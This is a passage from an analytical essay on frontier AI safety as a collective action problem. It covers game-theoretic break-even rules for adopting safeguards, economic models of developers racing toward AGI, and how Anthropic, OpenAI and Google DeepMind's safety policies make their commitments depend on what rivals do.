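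A company probably gains only modestly from preventing misuse, because most of the victims are strangers to it. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which governments could use to suppress political speech. A company may not recover the cost of preventing this unless the law makes it liable, and they say that Microsoft called for regulation for this reason. Safeguards can also drive customers away if they sometimes block legitimate work. For example, a security engineer who is blocked from testing her own network may move to a rival with fewer restrictions.

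### Published research and shared standards

Safety research depends much less on rivals taking part. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect when a model is being deceptive and publishes it, the others can all use it without repeating the work. This makes the research a best-shot good, meaning that the best single effort determines what is available to everyone. The usual danger with such goods is that everyone waits for somebody else to provide them. If a rival refuses to do the research, a developer's own work is more likely to be decisive. However, the discovery protects the public only from the systems of developers that apply it, and applying it may take time and money.

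Research can bring a developer reputation, recruits and better products. Blomquist and colleagues point out that work on understanding a model's inner workings may also help make models more capable, which gives a developer its own reasons to do such research and to keep the results secret. They also worry that treating this research as a public good could backfire, because a company that expects to have to share its discoveries may invest less in making them.

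A shared evaluation standard is a test that developers agree to run and report in the same way. If only one developer runs the test, buyers can't use the results to judge whether its model is safer than the others. Once most large developers run it, buyers can compare their models, and one refusal does little harm and may make buyers suspicious of the developer that refused.

Barrett regards common standards, such as those for measuring time, as the easiest kind of global public good to provide. Once enough countries use the same standard, the rest want to use it too, and nobody needs to enforce it. The same should hold for the format of a safety test, but is less likely to hold for its strictness, because a strict test costs more and may delay a product.

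In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes demanding research standards but concedes that a laboratory adopting them alone would have to document its work more fully and submit its safety claims to hostile checking while its competitors used the time to get ahead. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't show how rare such checks are, but the result is what one would expect if each laboratory is reluctant to undertake them alone.

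Plans for responding to accidents have a similar problem. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies underinvest in them because the benefits are spread across society, while whoever slows development or keeps resources in reserve bears the costs. Plans that companies draw up separately may also conflict in a crisis. A developer can still prepare on its own to shut down its system, so only the joint part of the plan depends on its rivals.

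### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If two developers are equally advanced and only one slows down, the other reaches the next level of capability as soon as it would have otherwise. The public gets no extra time before that capability exists, and the cautious developer falls behind.

A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival can hold back a new capability for up to four months before anyone else has it, and use the time to make its own system safer. A group of leaders can do the same. If every developer of closed models stopped improving them and the open-weight developers carried on, Epoch's average lag suggests that the best open-weight models would catch up in about four months. It would take longer if open-weight developers make some of their progress by copying the leaders.

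How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues list advantages such as customers who find it costly to switch and early access to scarce data, hardware and staff. They also cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market. Researchers who model the trade-off between speed and safety in a race usually assume that being first matters. If it matters less than developers believe, they lose less by slowing down than they fear.

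### A break-even rule for developers

The landowners' rule compares the cost of contributing with the chance that everyone else contributes. For a developer, the rule needs four further quantities:

- *v* is the private return, which an adopter receives whatever its rivals do.
- *g* is what each developer gains from every adopter, including itself.
- *h* is the further benefit to each developer if all of them adopt.
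- *d* is what an adopter loses to competitors if at least one rival does not adopt.

Let *p* be the chance that all the rivals adopt, and *c* the cost. A self-interested developer should adopt the measure if *v* + *g* + *ph* − (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *c*, which means that

*p* > (*c* + *d* − *v* − *g*) / (*h* + *d*)

For the dyke, *v*, *g* and *d* are all zero and *h* is the whole benefit *b*, so the rule reduces to *c*/*b*.

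Suppose safeguards cost each of the five developers with comparable models 1, and ending all misuse is worth 2 to each. Half of the misusers give up when a model refuses them, so each adopter stops 10% of misuse, which is worth 0.2 to every developer. Only full adoption stops the other half, who are more determined, and stopping them is worth another 1.0 to each developer. Suppose also that an adopter saves 0.4 in legal costs and lost reputation, and loses 0.3 in business if any rival goes without safeguards. The table adds these features one at a time. Its last column assumes that the rivals decide independently.

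| Situation | Break-even probability | Reliability needed from each of four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The whole benefit of 2 requires full adoption | 0.50 | 84% |
| Each adopter brings 0.2, and full adoption adds 1.0 | 0.80 | 95% |
| The adopter also gets a private return of 0.4 | 0.40 | 80% |
| The adopter also loses 0.3 if any rival abstains | 0.54 | 86% |

The second row shows that gains from partial adoption can weaken a developer's reason to adopt. They benefit the group, but they also allow free-riding. A developer gets 0.2 from each rival's safeguards without adopting any of its own, and its own safeguards bring it only 0.2 unless everyone else adopts too. The private return more than offsets this and lowers the break-even probability to 0.4, below the original 0.5. The competitive loss then raises it to about 0.54.

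A developer that holds back may also win customers from those that adopt. If all four rivals adopt, adopting is better than holding back by 0.6, so the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma if holding back brought in extra business worth more than 0.6.

Askell and colleagues make the same comparison in a rule for two companies. In the notation for two-player games, a company should cooperate if *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* exceeds *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the other company cooperating. It is therefore more willing to cooperate if it trusts the other company more (a higher *p*), gains more when both cooperate (a higher *R*), or loses less when it alone cooperates (a higher *S*). It is also more willing if it gains less from taking advantage of the other's cooperation (a lower *T*) or does worse when neither cooperates (a lower *P*).

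The two views of AI safety can be restated as different estimates of these quantities. People who see safety as a global public good expect *v* to be small and, for a weakest-link measure, *h* to be large. People who think safety pays for itself expect *v* to cover much of the cost. In the example, each extra 0.1 of private return lowers the break-even probability by about 0.08. If the private return reached 1.1, a self-interested developer would do at least as well by adopting even if it knew a rival would refuse. Containment probably comes closest to this, because accidents can be so expensive for the developer that causes them. Pacing is probably furthest away, because its private return is small and its competitive loss may be large.

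An impartial developer needs much less from its rivals. Its safeguards bring 0.2 to each of the five developers and save it another 0.4, for a total of 1.4 against a cost of 1. It also loses 0.3 in business, but most of that goes to its rivals, and even if all of it were wasted, the total would still be 1.1. It should therefore adopt the safeguards even if it is certain that one rival never will. If one developer refuses and the other four adopt, each of the five still gets 0.8 of the 1 that full adoption would bring, whereas an impartial landowner has no reason to repair his own stretch if his neighbour refuses.

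## What does one cautious AI developer achieve in models of a competitive race?

The break-even rule for developers assumed that an adopter loses a fixed amount of business to its rivals, and that its choice doesn't affect theirs. In a race, a developer that slows down loses more the further it falls behind, and its rivals may respond by slowing down or speeding up. Economists have published several models of such races, mostly in 2026 and mostly as working papers, which circulate before peer review. These economists disagree about how rivals respond.

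The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams choose how many safety precautions to take. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe it as a study of how the chance of a disaster depends on the teams' abilities, their hostility to one another and what they know. A team that cares enough about finishing first will skimp on precautions. Each team chooses only once, so the model can't show what happens when rivals see one team slow down.

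### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

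In this model, a firm may race even when it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose reaching AGI first and safely is worth 100 to a firm, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to it, whoever causes it. A rival's racing already creates a 60% chance of catastrophe. If the firm stays out, it can expect −60. If it joins, with an even chance of winning and no effect on the risk, it can expect −60 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = −40. AGI has a negative expected value even for a firm that is certain to be first (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20), but joining the race is still better than staying out. That would be true even if the firm's entry raised the risk to 70%, since it could then expect −70 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = −55.

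Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026; two of the three economists work there).

Firms in this position would all prefer a slower race. According to the Harris School, one firm can bring this about by convincingly committing to spend more on safety and move more cautiously. Its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A rival facing a slower opponent can move resources from speed to safety and still be as likely to win as before. But it could also keep its speed and gain a bigger lead, so it won't necessarily slow down.

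Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

However, *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) had found that once there are two competitors, adding more makes the players less reckless. In that model all players end up equally reckless, and the least cautious player alone determines which levels of danger can last, so making any other player more cautious would not change those levels. The two models share an author but have opposite results on extra competitors, which is a reason not to rely on either result alone.

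### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed *g*, more slowly than a racing firm's capability.

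There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, both firms face a shared hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. As the frontier moves further above the threshold, the hazard rises or stays the same. Only the leader can lower it by slowing down, because the follower's capability doesn't affect the frontier.

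A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Two firms level with the safety threshold can race, or they can pace by advancing together at speed *g*. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing from that point by the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would hurt the firms as much as the hazard they would actually face.

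| Effective hazard | When α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The limits come from what a firm gains by racing, which adds 1 − *g* to its speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because each firm's progress takes something from the other. If the effective hazard is smaller than this increase, racing is worth the risk and pacing can't last.

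A firm loses more by slowing down if its rival will race anyway. It gives up (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. If the rival never paces, a leader gains by pacing for a while only if the effective hazard is larger than (1 − *g*)α.

Between the two limits, the firms are in something like an assurance game, where each wants to pace if the other will. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is slightly ahead of the follower and level with the safety threshold. If the leader races immediately, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current profit. If it paces until the follower catches up, and the follower keeps racing, they are worth 0.340 times its current profit. The leader should therefore not slow down if its rival is certain to race.

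If the follower starts pacing once it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The break-even rule implies that the leader should try pacing if it thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to join in. This threshold is low because the leader gives up only a small lead by trying and can race again if the follower doesn't cooperate.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder. In another version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profit.

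In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of model time. If the hazard is 0.7, the maximum is only about 0.20, because the race a firm starts by cheating is less dangerous to it. A firm can therefore benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress before deployment.

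Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. A cautious firm in their model can give safety research time to catch up, but it can't speed it up. The model therefore leaves out safety discoveries that the firm might share with its rival.

### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three developers. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses what share to spend on making its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

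A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business worth, say, 100, and one of them also wins a prize of 300 for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer with a one-year head start over a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival.

Slowing down reduces the danger in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If the research didn't reduce the hazard, a delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and developers wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

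Suppose the three developers are level and one of them considers arriving a month later.

- It loses 0.25% of the value of what it expects, because later profits are worth less than earlier ones.
- Its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 5 from a prize of 300. It can expect 200 in all if there is no catastrophe (its business of 100 plus a third of the prize), so this is a loss of 2.5%.
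- It therefore accepts the delay only if that raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 2.75%, for instance from 25% to 25.7%.
- Its own systems carry only a third of the danger, so a month's delay by all three would bring about three times the benefit. The developer slows down only if such a joint delay is worth at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

A rule that delays all three developers by a month leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Each loses only 0.25%, so the rule is worthwhile if the delay brings a benefit of at least that much. A racing developer would need a benefit 33 times as large.

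With *n* developers, let *V* be the safety benefit of one more month's delay by all of them. A racing developer accepts the month if

*V* ≥ *nr* + κ(*n* − 1)π

and a common rule accepts it if *V* ≥ *r*. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

Gan's calculations give these results:

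| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
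| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The other rows show what would follow from that assumption under different rules or with different numbers of developers.

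If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, Gan finds that a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the starting chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the developers choose to spend half their computing power on research.

The common rule maximises the developers' joint profits. It leaves out customers' gains from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it isn't necessarily best for society. A research share of 0.06% is also close to a complete halt. A delay of no more than a year still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, so most of the benefit in this model depends on waiting several years.

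Developers race in this model because they want the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan finds that the prize explains 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed after the other cause. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates weighs less danger against the prize.

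### What one restrained developer achieves

Gan then holds one of the three developers to a slower speed and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the same share | Portion of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
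| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One of the three developers achieves somewhat less than a third of what all three could achieve together. Most of this comes from its own lower risk. If the rivals did not react when it cut its research to 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. Their slowdown lowers it further, to 57%.

Under Gan's formulas, this restraint makes the cautious developer arrive about four years after its rivals and cuts its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in 80. The next table gives the value each developer can expect, allowing for the chance of catastrophe. As before, a business without the prize is worth 100 and the prize is worth 300.

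| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | One developer | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 48 | 48 |
| It restrains itself, and the others race | 57% | 38 | 101 |
| It races, and the others keep to the common rule | 40% | 224 | 54 |
| All three keep to the common rule | 6% | 158 | 158 |

A self-interested developer that is the only one to restrain itself loses about a fifth of its expected value, while each rival's more than doubles. Their combined value rises from about 140 to 240. An impartial developer should therefore slow down even if it knows the others will not, and the case is stronger if it counts people outside the industry.

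This is very different from the dyke, where a lone repair achieves nothing. In Gan's model, each developer's systems add to the danger separately, so any developer that slows down reduces it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes only from the frontier, so a cautious firm stops reducing it once its rival moves ahead.

### Why rivals may slow down or speed up

When one developer slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and therefore a reason to slow down too. But the remaining rivals may also compete harder with each other. In a race of three, if one developer nearly drops out, each of the other two has almost an even chance of winning, and a month's lead improves an even chance by more than it improves a one-in-three chance.

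The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. Gan shows that when one of *n* developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than *n*(*n* − 2) times the business that each developer keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers, the rival always slows down. For rivals to slow down in larger races, the prize must be worth more than 3 times that business with three developers, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five.

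Gan's main example has three developers and a prize worth exactly 3 times a developer's business, so when one developer slows down very slightly, its two rivals keep the same speed. The rivals slow down if it cuts its research drastically, because each rival's chance of winning then rises to nearly a half and each has much more to lose.

This condition also helps explain the result that a credible commitment can leave every firm better off. A racing developer has already chosen the speed that suits it best, so slowing down slightly barely reduces its payoff. It gains from a safer race if its rivals respond by slowing down too, but the commitment leaves it worse off if they speed up.

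Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in being first. In Gan's model, a large prize makes rivals slow down, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to. But Gan fixes the share of resources spent on safety, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how to divide resources between safety and speed, so Gan's exact condition may not apply to their model.

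Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see and respond to each other's moves. That makes pacing possible, because a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to race as well. It also means that in the middle region, whether a follower paces or races depends on what it expects the leader to do next, not only on the costs and benefits. Gan's developers each choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down.

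All three papers use simplified firms. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms have the same opportunities and costs, and so do Gan's developers until one of them is held back. Real developers differ in their leads, their money and their fear of a catastrophe. Gan's model also leaves out profits earned during the takeoff, which could make a slowdown more or less expensive.

### Audits and open publication

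Safety rules don't necessarily slow a race. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each developer still gains as much as before by going faster, and the race doesn't slow down.

Audits could still reduce the danger if they led developers to do more safety research. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the faster race would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Gan doesn't estimate how well the accord's audits would work, so these figures apply only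 if the audits had such effects.

A voluntary pledge to limit speed would not hold in the model either, because a developer that breaks the common rule while the others keep to it gets 224 instead of 158.

Gan finds that if all developers published their capability research immediately, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also make the frontier they all share more dangerous, so no developer could ignore any of the harm it caused.

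In practice, a developer that publishes a few months late keeps a head start for those months, and it may keep its best discoveries secret. Foreign rivals could use the published research too, which Gan's model leaves out. A developer that published alone would give away its lead without giving the others a reason to slow down.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In Gan's example, a developer does better by racing than by following the common rule, whether the other two race or follow it. But all three do better if they all follow the rule than if they all race, so the choice is a prisoner's dilemma.

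*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this is the wrong picture when the danger is great enough, because a catastrophe would also destroy the winner. Suppose that two developers can build a superhuman AI or pause. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the cost of a catastrophe, both compared with a world in which neither builds. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe, a developer that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. It does better by pausing too if

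*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a chance of catastrophe above 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If it is 99 times as bad, any chance above 1% does. The essay accepts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance is lower.

In an assurance game, a developer still has to judge whether its rival will pause. Suppose that *D* is 9 times *W*, and that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. A self-interested developer should then pause only if it is at least this confident in its rival:

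| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

These figures use the essay's assumption that two builders create no more danger than one, so a developer that pauses alone doesn't make anyone safer. If each builder added to the danger, as in Gan's model, a developer could justify pausing with less confidence that its rival would pause too.

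*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's objection that a rival could build its system in secret and win before anyone could respond. Unlike the victim of a nuclear attack, a developer that has lost this race can't retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence works only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

That figure is correct only if the loss from a catastrophe is no larger than the gain from winning. Ash's worry about secrecy is stronger. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities supports it, since a long enough lag can make pacing impossible in the middle region even though both firms prefer pacing to a race.

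*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a different rebuttal. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. If a rival will race anyway, a firm faces much of the same risk whether or not it races too, so the risk does little to deter it. The firm that preferred −40 to −60 reasoned this way.

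But this argument starts from the assumption that the rival will race. It explains why fear of catastrophe may not stop a race that has already begun, which can happen in an assurance game too. It doesn't show that a firm would race if it expected its rival to pause. The same paper suggests that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment by making a firm bear more of the cost itself.

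Abraham and colleagues reach a conclusion close to the essay's, although their title calls the race a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The countries are more likely to accelerate if the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of accelerating. If the risks seem larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

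*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma but disputes their estimate of the payoffs. It argues that these supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what developers' leaders count as a loss. In Gan's model, a developer loses only its business in a catastrophe, which is roughly as bad as winning is good. A lone racer would prefer to stop only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 50%, but racing alone creates a chance of only 40%. A company that considers only its profits can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger is enormous. If its leaders also count their own deaths and everyone else's, the same race may be an assurance game for them.

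One developer that sees little danger can start a race. Suppose two developers both think a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning is good, but the first puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the second puts it at 5%. The second will build whatever the first does, because 5% is below its limit of 10%. If the first knows this, it expects to lose 2.6 times *W* by pausing alone and 1.8 times *W* by building, so it builds too. It would have paused if the second had shared its estimate of the danger.

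## How have AI developers acted when rivals had not adopted the same measures?

Developers have taken several burdensome precautions without waiting for their rivals, but most of these also protected the developer that took them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reserved the right to do less on measures that are much less effective unless rivals adopt them too. Anthropic had once gone further, promising in 2023 to stop if it could not make its models safe enough, but it dropped that promise in 2026.

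### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI developer. The policy consisted of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

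Anthropic's promise always had an exception for the conduct of rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent it. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its danger thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards, and it would also press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding.

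Anthropic did carry out the part of the policy that it could manage alone. In May 2025, it activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It later judged that it had done so "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

The next levels looked much harder. RAND, a research institute, had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights. It considered this standard "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to meet it. A developer that promised to pause until such security existed could have had to stop indefinitely.

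### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was a collective action problem. If it slowed down to add safeguards and its rivals did not, it would fall behind and less careful developers would take the lead.

Anthropic also gave two reasons why it had failed to get others to adopt similar measures. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade companies and governments to act together, but it couldn't tell clearly from its tests when that had happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, American policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

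Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, even if it acts alone. Its more demanding recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, and a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance these recommendations", but it doesn't promise to follow them alone.

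According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will now adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if the evidence is strong and the cost is comparable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the revised pledge, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

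Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version in mid-November 2026. It has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic has summarised each of the four revisions since February without mentioning a change to those commitments. In version 3.1, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

Anthropic's old and new rules both depend on what rivals do, but they have opposite defaults. Suppose five developers follow the old rule, under which each keeps strong safeguards unless a rival lacks them. If all five start with strong safeguards, none has grounds to drop them, but if one drops them anyway, the other four may do the same.

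Suppose all five developers follow the new rule and adopt strong safeguards only when the others do. If none has them at the start, all five can wait forever without breaking the rule. Regan found the same flaw in telling Whiff and Poof each to push only if the other does. Without the provision about a clear lead, no developer would have to go first.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

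OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, already had written exceptions before Anthropic's revision. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

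In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good. It said that some measures benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and presented these measures as recommendations to the industry. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether other developers do.

| Policy | Starting point | If rivals are less careful |
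|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Adequate safeguards or a pause | It can loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, second version | Adequate safeguards or a pause | It can lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommendations to the industry | It may not adopt them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that match the danger | It can lower them, but must stay more protective than the rival |
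| Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards already in place | It need not add stronger ones unless it has a clear lead |

Version 3.0 therefore moved Anthropic closer to the position that Google DeepMind had taken a year earlier. Unlike the others, OpenAI's clause requires the company to stay more protective than a careless rival, so it can't use that rival as an excuse for being equally careless. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met this condition.

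Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had written grounds for doing so.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund report that he defends the change by saying that the existing safeguards took great effort, the highest security standards are not yet possible, and sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". In terms of the break-even rule for developers, his defence implies that a pause has greater downsides than Anthropic had expected and that rivals are less likely to adopt the same measures.

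Anthropic also argues that falling behind would harm the public, because it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". This could change the calculation for an impartial developer, which gained 0.4 by adopting safeguards alone in the earlier example of five developers with comparable models. That figure includes lost business only as a transfer of money to rivals, but the public may be worse off if the business goes to a less careful company.

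Suppose this does 2 units of harm whenever at least one rival goes without safeguards, while ending all misuse is worth 10 units to the five developers together. An impartial developer should then adopt the safeguards only if the chance that all four rivals will adopt them is above about 23%. Without this harm, it should adopt them however low that chance is.

The argument works if the developer really is more careful than the company that would overtake it, but every developer can believe this about itself. A company that cared only about profit would also want to keep up, so outsiders can't tell the developer's motive from the decision alone.

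Anthropic's old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have to stop work. Under version 3.0, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can call the risk unacceptable without having to stop. Anthropic therefore has less reason to avoid admitting a risk, but the admission also commits it to less.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. But he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, which makes future trust and coordination harder, both between developers and with governments. His objection bears on whether rivals will follow, because a developer now has less reason to believe another's promise of caution.

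In a second post, Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He adds that Anthropic presents its list of recommendations as what the industry must do to keep people safe, so if the list of its own measures falls short of that, those measures are presumably inadequate by Anthropic's standard.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They agree that the collective action problem is real. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and they prefer that it say so honestly than make a promise it would not keep. They still think the change involved a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have galvanised others to act. On this view, Anthropic would have made joint action more likely by accepting the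 disadvantage of stopping.

They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that would place little burden on it and not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or a requirement that its board approve the release of very capable models. They argue that if the main obstacle is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic's reversal weakens coordination less if rivals never believed the old promise. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's study kept their pledges much less often when it was not in their interest. Anthropic now holds that pausing while rivals carried on would have been bad for safety as well as for the company, so a shrewd rival had reason to doubt the promise from the beginning. Employees and the public had less reason to doubt it, so the reversal has probably damaged their trust more than it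 has changed rivals' expectations.

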